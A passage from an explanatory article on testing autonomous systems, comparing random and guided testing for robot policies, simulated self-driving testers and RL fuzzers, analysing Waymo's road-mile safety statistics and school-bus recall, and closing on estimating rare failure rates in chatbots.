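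| GR00T-N1.6 | 95.7% | 84.8% | 97.1% | 78.2% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| π0 | 95.7% | 100% | 100% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 72.7% |
| OpenVLA | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 70.1% |

Random testing had already found a failure on nearly every object, as the detection formula predicts. Each object appears about 29 times in 200 random scenes, and a robot that drops the spoon on only 10% of attempts has a 95% chance of dropping it at least once in 29 attempts.

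The sorted version found the most failures for GR00T-N1.6 but covered only about six of the seven objects, fewer than random testing. Kanwal and colleagues think it concentrated on the objects with the highest predicted chance of failure. The weighted version found nearly as many failures and covered slightly more objects than random testing, which makes it the better choice for most testers. The number of failures for GR00T-N1.6 rose by more than 80%, but coverage of positions improved by at most seven points.

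Objects and positions only roughly approximate defect classes. A robot might drop a spoon because it misjudges where the handle is, or because it can't reach the far corner of the table, and counting by object would group these as one problem. The extra failures may therefore include some kinds that random testing missed. They could also be useful for retraining, but the experiment did not test this.

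The predictor in FATE-VLA could learn within 200 scenes because a third or more of random scenes failed, but random testing also finds plenty of failures at that rate. If GR00T-N1.6 had failed as rarely as the humanoid of Uesato and colleagues, 200 scenes would almost certainly have produced no failures, and the whole run would have been adaptive random testing. To find rare failures, the predictor needs information beyond the system's recorded failures, such as data from weaker versions of the system or near misses.

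### Why 65% is not the robot's failure rate

GR00T-N1.6's success rate was 64.4% in one test and 34.7% in the other. Only the choice of scenes changed, and the robot was equally capable in both tests, though Kanwal and colleagues describe the result as a drop in its success rate.

Suppose 30% of all scenes fall in a difficult region, and a robot fails in 80% of those scenes and 15% of the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 15%, or 34.5%. If a tester uses a predictor to run 80% of the tests in the difficult region, the share of failing tests is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 15%, or 67%. A better predictor would raise this share further without any change in the robot.

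Weighting can't correct the figure as it does in DeepEST, because the chance of choosing any particular scene is unknown. The 35.6% from random testing is a fair estimate for scenes spread evenly over the simulator's table and the seven objects. It would apply to a kitchen only if the same objects and positions occurred equally often there.

A predictor can also help choose tests for estimating performance. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, used one on a physical robot, where each trial takes a person's time. They varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera angle, and scored each trial on a scale, for example from 0 for complete failure to 10 for full success. After some random trials, they used the predictor to choose the trials that would be most informative about the robot's performance in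 untested conditions, whether or not it predicted failure there.

To check the resulting map of performance, they ran more than 700 trials for each of three tasks, 2,331 in total. With a limit of 100 trials, their method typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random testing. Uesato and colleagues saved far more, but random testing was much more effective here because nearly every trial is informative when a robot's score varies from trial to trial. If a humanoid falls only once in 110,000 attempts, a random test almost always ends with it still standing.

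## Simulated driving and a lead over random testing that vanished

Xu and colleagues may have exaggerated their predictor's advantage in driving by drawing the random tests from easier roads. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, presented MORLOT, a tester that learns by trial and error how to make a self-driving car break the rules. They reported that MORLOT did much better than random testing on the same roads, but the program that counted violations missed most of the ones random testing caused.

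### A tester that controls the traffic

The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car using a camera and a laser scanner. It drove in CARLA, a realistic simulator, and at the time was the highest-ranked publicly available system on CARLA's leaderboard. Each drive started with another car 10 metres ahead and a pedestrian 20 metres away. While TransFuser drove, the tester kept choosing from 17 small changes, such as turning the front car's steering wheel slightly, making the pedestrian walk faster or thickening the fog.

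The aim was to make TransFuser break as many of six requirements as possible. It had to stay in its lane, stop at red lights, reach its destination in time, and avoid hitting vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects.

MORLOT uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each possible change. Each entry estimates how much reward that change will eventually bring in that situation, and MORLOT updates the entries as it runs. For most requirements, the reward is 1 divided by the distance to a violation, and the reward for a violation is one million. MORLOT has a separate table for each requirement. At each step, it uses the table for the requirement that earned the highest reward in the last step, among those not yet violated. If the front car is 10 metres from TransFuser's car and the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so MORLOT tries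 to cause a collision with the front car. It makes all its choices at random at first, but the random share falls to 10% over the first 48 minutes.

Random testing chose from the same 17 changes throughout. Ul Haq and colleagues ran each method for four hours on each of three routes (a straight road, a left turn and a right turn) and repeated this ten times. MORLOT found violations of more requirements on every route. Counting a tie as half a win, a MORLOT run had a 91% chance of beating a random-testing run on the straight road, 99% on the left turn and 94% on the right turn.

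The largest difference was in collisions with the front car. MORLOT caused at least one in all ten runs on the straight road, all ten on the left turn and two on the right turn. Random testing caused none in 30 runs. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the front car well enough to cause a collision.

### A setting that hid the collisions

In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 20 runs of each method on each route, which took 720 hours of computation. In the published code, they found an initially undocumented setting called "RL" that controls how the program detects violations.

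CARLA's sensors record every collision in a file. With the setting on, MORLOT reads the file after each step. Random testing looks at it only at the end of a drive and so misses almost everything that happened earlier. It then has to infer collisions from the distance between the centres of the boxes that CARLA draws around objects, and this distance can stay above zero even when the boxes overlap. The setting should be off for random testing, but it was on by default. These are the average numbers of violations per four-hour run:

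| Route | MORLOT | Random testing, equal detection | Random testing, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When violations were detected equally well for both methods, MORLOT no longer had a lead over random testing. The two methods also broke about the same number of requirements, between two and four of the six in every run, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The default setting had missed between 64% and 79% of the violations that random testing caused. Since MORLOT and the default version of random testing both matched the original study's results, Ul Haq and colleagues had very probably used the default.

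On the left turn, random testing averaged 9.2 collisions with the front car per run under equal detection, but registered none in 20 runs under the default setting. The original study also compared MORLOT with two search methods that don't learn during a drive, and neither registered a collision with the front car. The default setting may have affected those methods too, but Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun them.

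### Why MORLOT learned almost nothing

A Q-learning table is useful only if the same situations recur. MORLOT describes a situation by 19 numbers, including the positions and speeds of both cars. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10^19 situations. Ul Haq and colleagues describe rounding the numbers and dividing the road into a grid, but Giamattei and colleagues found that the code used the continuous values. The table gained a new row at almost every step, so it rarely held earlier results for the situation MORLOT was in.

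The rewards made this worse, because MORLOT earned a high reward for getting TransFuser near a fixed object. Once MORLOT had broken the easy requirements, it often spent the rest of its time trying to make TransFuser hit one. Neither method caused such a collision on any route.

### A redesigned learner that did beat random testing

In another 720 hours of tests, Giamattei and colleagues gave the learner the single goal of causing a collision with the front car. They replaced the table with a small neural network, which can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. They also ended each drive once TransFuser had overtaken the front car, since a collision was no longer possible.

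On the straight road and the right turn, the new learner caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. On the straight road, it also caused its first collision an hour earlier on average. The improvement came from the network, since a version with the single goal but the old table did no better than random testing.

On the left turn, the new learner did significantly worse than random testing, with a running total of collisions that was 37% lower on average over the four hours. It earned a small reward at every step for bringing the cars close together, so it learned to steer the front car back towards TransFuser's car, which seldom led to a collision on this route. Random testing succeeded partly by luck. Only four of the 17 changes affect the front car, and they tend to cancel out. On a scale where 0 is straight and 1 is fully turned, the steering is typically about 0.11 from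 straight after 1,000 random steps, whereas always turning the same way would reach 1 in 100 steps. The front car therefore drove almost straight into an obstacle at the start of the bend, and TransFuser ran into it.

Most of the extra collisions probably revealed nothing new. Giamattei and colleagues found the same pattern on all three routes. The front car stopped partly in TransFuser's lane, often after hitting an obstacle, and TransFuser failed to avoid it. A developer could learn about this defect from a few random runs on the left turn. A guided search matters more on the right turn, where random testing caused only nine such collisions in the replication's 20 runs, so at least 11 runs had none.

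### MDPFuzz and its simpler version

Guidance also reportedly helped MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for agents that make a series of decisions. MDPFuzz alters a starting situation and keeps the result for further changes if the agent earned less reward than before, or if the events that followed were unlike those in earlier tests. The second rule is a form of coverage. In 2022, Pang and colleagues found that MDPFuzz did better with this rule than without it, but they did not include random testing in the comparison.

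Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious errors in the code. For one task, the program stored the end of each test instead of its beginning, so later tests started from situations where the agent had already failed or succeeded. For another task, about a fifth of the alterations changed nothing. The version without coverage existed for only one task, and it ran slower because it computed coverage it didn't use. After they corrected the errors and added the missing versions, the version without coverage found more failures in three of the four original tasks.

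They then rewrote both fuzzers from scratch and compared them with random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per run. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on every task, including 33% more in CARLA. Speed can't explain this result, because all the methods ran the same number of tests.

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six tasks. On the seventh, landing a spacecraft, all three methods did equally well, and Mazouni and colleagues did not determine why. The agent failed on only about 0.5% of starting situations, and they suspected that these were spread evenly, which would give a search no pattern to use. But when they ran four million evenly spaced tests, they found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, where a fuzzer that alters earlier tests should have an advantage.

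### Five fuzzers and random testing in 2026

The largest recent comparison, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) by Kang, You and colleagues, gave random testing and five fuzzers 12 hours each on three tasks, with five runs per method. In MountainCar, an agent rocks a weak car back and forth until it can climb out of a valley. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to stay upright on rough ground, and in CARLA, an agent drives through a city. The agents failed in 1.1% of random tests in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA.

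MDPFuzz took part in an updated version, apparently the simpler one without coverage. QDFuzz looks for crashes in many different kinds of behaviour, and CureFuzz favours situations that seem new to a small network. G-Model generates unusual situations with a diffusion model, the technology behind many image generators. SeqDivFuzz stops a test early if events resemble those in previous tests. These are the average results, where a kind is a cluster of crashes with similar movements:

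| Method | Crashes, MountainCar | Crashes, BipedalWalker | Crashes, CARLA | Kinds, BipedalWalker | Kinds, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 2.0 | 8.4 |

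On the two simpler tasks, random testing found more crashes than every method except MDPFuzz, and three of the fuzzers found less than a quarter as many as random testing did. Part of the gap came from the time spent choosing tests. G-Model ran only 39% as many tests as random testing on MountainCar, but the same number in CARLA, where the simulator takes most of the time. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discarded starting situations so quickly that they ran out of tests before the 12 hours were over.

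The cost ratio c, the time a designed test takes compared with a random one, explains why MDPFuzz's lead depended on the task:

| Task | Time per random test | MDPFuzz's time per test, relative to random | MDPFuzz's crashes per test, relative to random | MDPFuzz's total crashes, relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.07 seconds | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.10 seconds | 1.24 | 1.84 | 1.49 |
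| CARLA | 18 seconds | 1.25 | 2.31 | 1.85 |

On MountainCar, the guidance made crashes 44% more likely but each test took 40% longer, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. In CARLA, guidance more than doubled the chance of a crash, with a similar increase in time per test.

Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance becomes critical as tasks get more complex. That is probably true for finding many crashes, but the evidence from CARLA is rather weak. MDPFuzz's results varied so much between the five runs that its lead of 134 crashes is less than twice the standard error. QDFuzz's lead of 38 could easily be due to chance. G-Model's lead of 31 is more reliable because its runs gave similar results.

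Random testing looks considerably better at finding different kinds of crash. In CARLA, it found about three times as many kinds as MDPFuzz, though it caused little more than half as many crashes. G-Model found the most kinds there, but on BipedalWalker it found only two, compared with nearly 16 for random testing. The measure is fairly crude, since many of the averages are exactly 2.0, which may be the lowest number the clustering method can return. The methods found almost entirely different crash-causing starting situations, and Kang and colleagues recommend combining several methods.

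### A crash that another agent survives

A fuzzer can place a car where no driver could avoid an accident. To exclude such cases, Kang and colleagues ran a second, separately trained agent in every situation where the first one crashed. They counted the crash only if the second agent completed the task, which showed that the crash was avoidable.

The second agents failed none of the random tests on MountainCar and BipedalWalker but 2.5% of those in CARLA, so the check can reject valid failures in CARLA. For example, if both agents drive into a lorry stopped in fog, the crash doesn't count, even though a competent driver would have braked. DeepXplore similarly misses mistakes that all its networks share. The check is still useful for comparing methods, as long as it doesn't reject many more valid crashes from one method than from another.

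### Training on the crashes

Kang and colleagues also trained the BipedalWalker agent further on the crashes each method had found, and then tested it on the same 1,000 random situations as before. It had originally failed in 16 of them. From the reported rates, these are the approximate numbers afterwards:

| Source of the training crashes | Old failures fixed | New failures | Total failures afterwards |
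|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| QDFuzz | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| G-Model | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 14 | 14 | 16 |

Every repair fixed most of the old failures but caused at least nine new ones, so Frankl and colleagues' assumption that fixes cause no new failures does not hold here. Random testing provided the worst training data, but it was useful for checking the repairs, because testing a repair with the same fuzzer that supplied its training data gave misleading results. For example, after the agent was trained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes, but the agent failed slightly more often on the random situations.

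### What a fair comparison needs

A study that claims an advantage over random testing has to include random testing in its main experiment. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared two learning testers on six roads in CARLA. Both beat random search in a pilot study, so the researchers left random search out of the main experiments. Those experiments therefore don't show whether the advantage varied between roads, as it did for Giamattei and colleagues.

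*SimFusion* (2026), by Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, does include a random control, but only for its choice of simulator. The method predicts when a fast, simple simulator will give the same verdict as a slow, realistic one, and uses the slow one only when they are likely to disagree. It found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that always used the realistic simulator. A version that picked the simulator at random did worse, which shows that the predictions helped. But all the versions used the same guided search to choose driving situations, so the study doesn't show whether that search is better than random testing.

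Both methods also need the same oracle. Researchers can check this before the experiment by staging a collision under each method and making sure both register it. This check would probably have exposed the problem in the MORLOT study within minutes.

Each method should get the same amount of time, including time spent on training or choosing tests. When Mazouni and colleagues gave every method 5,000 tests, tracking coverage more than doubled MDPFuzz's running time on most tasks, which a comparison by number of tests alone would hide. But a time limit also favors efficient code and fast hardware, so a study should report the number of tests as well.

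Both methods also have to use the same input space, and the researchers should say how random testing samples it. A random tester that chose whole manoeuvres, such as overtaking or changing lanes, would move the front car much further than one that nudged the steering wheel, and could get very different results. Any validity check should apply to both methods, and reporting how many failures it rejected for each would show whether it favoured one.

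Five runs are too few when results vary as much as MDPFuzz's did in CARLA. Running each method 20 times would take 240 hours per method, but it would reduce the standard error of MDPFuzz's average from about 72 crashes to about 36. A lead of 134 crashes would then be hard to attribute to chance.

Finally, testers should count distinct failures. Kang and colleagues call a crash unique if either the starting situation or the agent's path differs from those of other crashes, so two nearly identical falls can count as two. Grouping crashes by movement is better, but someone still has to check examples from each group to see whether they share a cause. When Kang and colleagues checked a few BipedalWalker crashes, one group contained forward falls at low speed and another contained backward falls, which a developer would probably need to fix separately.

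## Driverless taxis and what road miles reveal

A driverless taxi meets whatever traffic is on the road, rather than traffic chosen by researchers as in a simulator, so its miles are close to random tests drawn from the operational profile. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven a great many such miles, and regulators and school officials have documented one of its defects in unusual detail.

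Road miles are still not ideal random tests, because miles driven in the same storm are not independent and the mix of driving conditions changes whenever the company adds a city or a new kind of road. A good record on city streets is weak evidence about freeways. Weaver (2026), in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, reports that the company stopped these rides in November 2026 after two traffic incidents.

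### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. They compared them with American drivers, whose death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile is one test, the calculation behind the rule of three gives the distance a fleet must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower:

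n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Even then, a fleet that really is safer than human drivers would probably fail, because it would still cause some deaths:

| Fleet's true death rate, relative to human drivers | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.0 | 5% |
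| 20% lower | 2.4 | 9% |
| 50% lower | 1.5 | 22% |
| 90% lower | 0.3 | 74% |

Once someone has died, the tester has to count deaths and compare rates, which takes much longer. Suppose the fleet's true rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause D deaths, the fleet causes 0.8·D on average, and chance typically moves this number up or down by √(0.8·D). For 95% confidence that the fleet is better, the gap of 0.2·D has to be at least 1.645 times this variation:

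0.2·D ≥ 1.645 · √(0.8·D).

This gives D ≥ 54, or about 5 billion miles. But a fleet that drives exactly this far has about a 50% chance of passing, since its count will be above average about half the time. To raise the chance to 80%, the tester replaces 1.645 with 2.49, which increases the distance to about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving for the 100 cars.

Halving the improvement to be detected more than quadruples the distance required. For deaths and injuries, Kalra and Paddock estimated distances of hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

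### What Waymo's 271 million miles can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the first calculation. But Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its statistics, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance, so a small difference in either direction could easily be due to chance.

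Injuries are much more common than deaths, and here the miles are sufficient. The counts below follow from the rates and reductions that Waymo publishes:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

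With three serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average extends to about nine, which is still far below 58.

The human figures are the less reliable side of the comparison. Waymo takes them from police records for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison doesn't account for the time of day, and the human group includes drunk and distracted drivers. None of these problems seems large enough to erase the difference.

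An independent study found a smaller but still substantial advantage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American institute funded by insurers, puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Driverless-car companies must report even tiny bumps, so the researchers first had to decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), only 22% of 736 reported crashes met this standard. These included 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, where the human rate implies roughly 200.

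The advantage also varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

All these totals combine many versions of the software. The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same, but a new release can introduce a defect that no earlier mile could have revealed. At two million miles a week, a release used for eight weeks covers about 16 million miles. If nobody died during that time, the tester could conclude only that the release's death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate. Earlier miles still provide some evidence, because most of the software carries over, but nobody knows exactly how much weight to give them.

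### Cars that passed stopped school buses

One software release made Waymo's cars drive past school buses while children were getting on or off. All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. None of the known violations caused a crash, so the defect had no effect on the crash statistics.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's cars already had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on.

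The first case that Waymo attributes to this fault occurred on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The company's monitoring caught the event, but its engineers didn't identify the cause until October, while investigating a rise in such cases.

A media report separately showed a Waymo car in Atlanta, also on 22 September, stopping for a school bus and then driving around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. This may have been the same event. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October because of the report. Since Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, the regulator thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

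No bus driver in Austin had reported a problem. The Atlanta case prompted the school district to review footage from its bus cameras (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The district found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*).

The August release may not explain all the violations. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September, so its count leaves out at least seven of the Austin violations. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), and some of those may also predate the release. Waymo's cars may have had other problems with school buses before August, or some cases may have had unrelated causes.

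### What the recall fixed

Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

The Austin district counted five more violations after Waymo told it about the update in a letter of 5 November, but those cars may not have received the update yet. Later violations are harder to explain that way. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation by 1 December and says that Waymo refused the district's request to stop driving while children were using the buses. Four more violations between 11 December and 12 January brought the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally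 passing school buses*.

The rate in Austin fell from about 1.5 violations a week before mid-November to about 0.6 a week over the next two months. This fits Waymo's statement that its performance had improved materially. But school holidays account for part of the fall, and chance could account for some of the rest because there were so few cases.

The violation on 12 January had another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether there was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The danger to a child crossing the road is the same as with the earlier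 defect, but changing the rule about obstructing buses could not have fixed this one.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether Waymo's update was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026.

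The update may have lowered the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the faulty software was on the road for about three months and the period after the update is much longer. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, notes that the filing keeps the total confidential. In Austin's public count, 19 of the 24 violations up to mid-January came before the update was complete, so the regulator must have counted other cases too. Without the total, the dates and the number of buses the cars met, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can calculate how much the rate changed.

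### Would a school-bus test have found it earlier?

Although a stopped school bus is an obvious hazard to test, a few standard tests might not have revealed this defect, because the cars usually behaved correctly. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 2,000 a week, they would have had about 16,000 during the eight weeks when the faulty software was widely installed. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, or fewer than one per 1,000 encounters, although the true rate of violations must be higher if cameras missed some.

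If the software failed in one of every 1,000 encounters, 20 randomly varied bus tests would have a 2% chance of exposing the fault. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 tests. At one minute each, a simulator could run them in 50 hours on a single computer. On the road, a fleet that met one bus per 1,000 miles would have to drive three million miles, which took Waymo about a week and a half. The first known case fits this estimate fairly well, as it came about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Random testing on the road therefore produced a failure quickly, but a simulator could have produced one before any children were at risk.

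A tester who knew something about the software could have needed far fewer tests. The software's rules to wait for school buses and to avoid blocking them could conflict, and the August release changed the predictions used to choose between them. Hamlet and Taylor's suspicion testing would run extra tests on recently changed code like this. The tester could replay recorded bus encounters with the old and new versions and look for cases where only the new version drove on.

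The recall report does not mention any school-bus tests before the August release. Waymo may have had none, or it may have had tests that the software passed because they did not include the relevant situation.

A later designed test gives some reason for caution. In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director as saying that two or three more violations followed. These don't prove that the session failed, since it was partly meant to collect data on the buses' lights. But seven buses in a parking lot can't reproduce a busy street, and testing the car alone would not reveal that a remote assistant might give it the wrong answer.

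### Making rare events common

Simulation saves the most time when it also makes dangerous events more common. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 miles, and the driverless car crashes in 1% of these cases. On the road, this causes one crash in 10 million miles. If a simulator makes these cut-ins 1,000 times as common, the car crashes once in 10,000 miles. The tester can then count each crash as a thousandth of a crash, the same kind of weighting DeepEST uses, and estimate the crash rate on the road from far fewer miles.

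Real traffic is harder to alter because a crash may depend on many small decisions by several drivers. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make these decisions:

1. Build a simulator in which the surrounding cars behave like human drivers in recorded traffic.
2. Let the network decide when one of these cars should do something dangerous, such as cutting in.
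3. Train the network only on the moments that affect safety, and remove the long uneventful stretches between them.
4. Run the driverless car in the altered traffic, and weight each crash by how likely the same events would be in ordinary traffic.

The third step matters because almost every moment of ordinary driving is uneventful, so a network trained on all of it gets very little useful information. Feng, Sun and colleagues reported that their method evaluated a car 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in ordinary traffic. At the upper end, 2,750 miles of testing would replace 275 million.

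MORLOT also controlled the traffic around a car, but it was used only to find violations. The weights allow Feng, Sun and colleagues to estimate a crash rate as well. But if the simulated drivers never do something that real drivers do, weighting cannot correct the estimate for its absence. For example, testing in a simulator without school buses would have found no faults in how the August release behaved around them.

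### Test scenarios from crash records

Past crashes can help a tester decide what a simulator should include. Safety organisations already use them to write standard tests, such as one where the car ahead brakes suddenly, but these tests vary only a few numbers and may leave out circumstances such as roadworks. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) used language models to turn crash reports into simulations automatically.

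They began with 2,295 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA. Removing those without a public description left 1,911. They then kept only the crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, since these were easiest to simulate, and this left 235. The selection worked as follows:

1. Record the type of road, the movement of each vehicle and whether there were roadworks.
2. Convert the written description into six numbers that roughly capture its meaning.
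3. Sort the crashes into 20 clusters of similar cases.
4. Have a language model write one typical crash for each cluster and turn it into settings for the simulator.
5. If the simulated car doesn't crash, let the model adjust the settings once to bring the vehicles closer together.

Selecting one scenario per cluster gives rare kinds of crash more weight. Only nine of the 235 crashes involved roadworks, so a random sample of 20 would include fewer than one on average, and none in 44% of cases. The scenarios selected from the clusters included three. This is partition testing again, with one test per class regardless of size.

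The simulated car crashed in four of the 20 scenarios before any adjustment, and all four contained traffic cones. In one of them, the cones were there only because the language model had added roadworks by mistake. The driving program kept a safe distance from other vehicles but often failed to react to small obstacles. In other scenarios it avoided a crash by braking early and swerving back and forth, which would pass a test that counts only collisions.

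After the adjustment, the smallest distance between the vehicles fell in 14 of the other 16 scenarios. A smaller gap is not a failure, though, and any crash produced this way would still need a validity check.

Parashar and Fan compared only the scenarios before and after the adjustment, not their method against random selection, hand-written scenarios or any other baseline. Running 20 randomly selected crash reports through the same language models would be an easy and informative comparison. The driving program was also a simple set of rules for following other cars, so the experiment doesn't show how many defects the method would find in a learned system such as Waymo's.

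The early school-bus violations caused no collisions, so a list of scenarios based only on crash reports would have left them out, however long it was. A tester would also need traffic citations, complaints and the company's own records of cars that behaved strangely.

### Surprises on the road

Road driving can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a simulator. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* lists several recent examples from Waymo. In April 2026, a car in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of road even though its software had detected that the water might be too deep. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark, blocking streets and delaying emergency crews. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars manually.

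A tester could easily have listed a dark traffic light as a test case. But a simulation of one car at one junction would show only a delay. In San Francisco, the same failure affected many cars at once and became a problem for the whole city. Independent random tests would also miss this, because they treat each car's failure as a separate event.

Finding defects on the road also puts other people at risk, which a test budget in miles or hours doesn't count. For known hazards, such as school buses, this risk is a strong reason to run thousands of simulated tests before each release, even if road driving would reveal the same fault within two weeks. Road miles may be the only way to find unknown hazards, but a company can limit the risk by installing new software on a few cars first. If a car encounters a school bus once every 1,000 miles and fails in one of every 1,000 encounters, 100 cars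 that each drive 100 miles a day would take about 100 days on average to produce one school-bus violation.

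## Chatbots and agents whose failures are too rare for a test sample

Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, but language models answer billions of prompts a day. At that volume, a failure too rare to appear in any ordinary test can still reach many users. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in ten million:

| Prompts answered | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
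|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (a safety test) | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 1 million (a small public trial) | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 billion (a day of heavy use) | 100 | practically 100% |

If all 5,000 test prompts get safe answers, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.06%. That would still allow 600,000 dangerous answers in a billion. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, a tester would need about 30 million safe answers in a row, and a person or a program would have to judge them all.

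Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, point out that observing no failures in a test does not mean the failure rate is zero. They cite a study that found no cases of one unwanted behaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 930. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying failure rates by query volumes, and finds that comparisons between models change when failure is defined more broadly.

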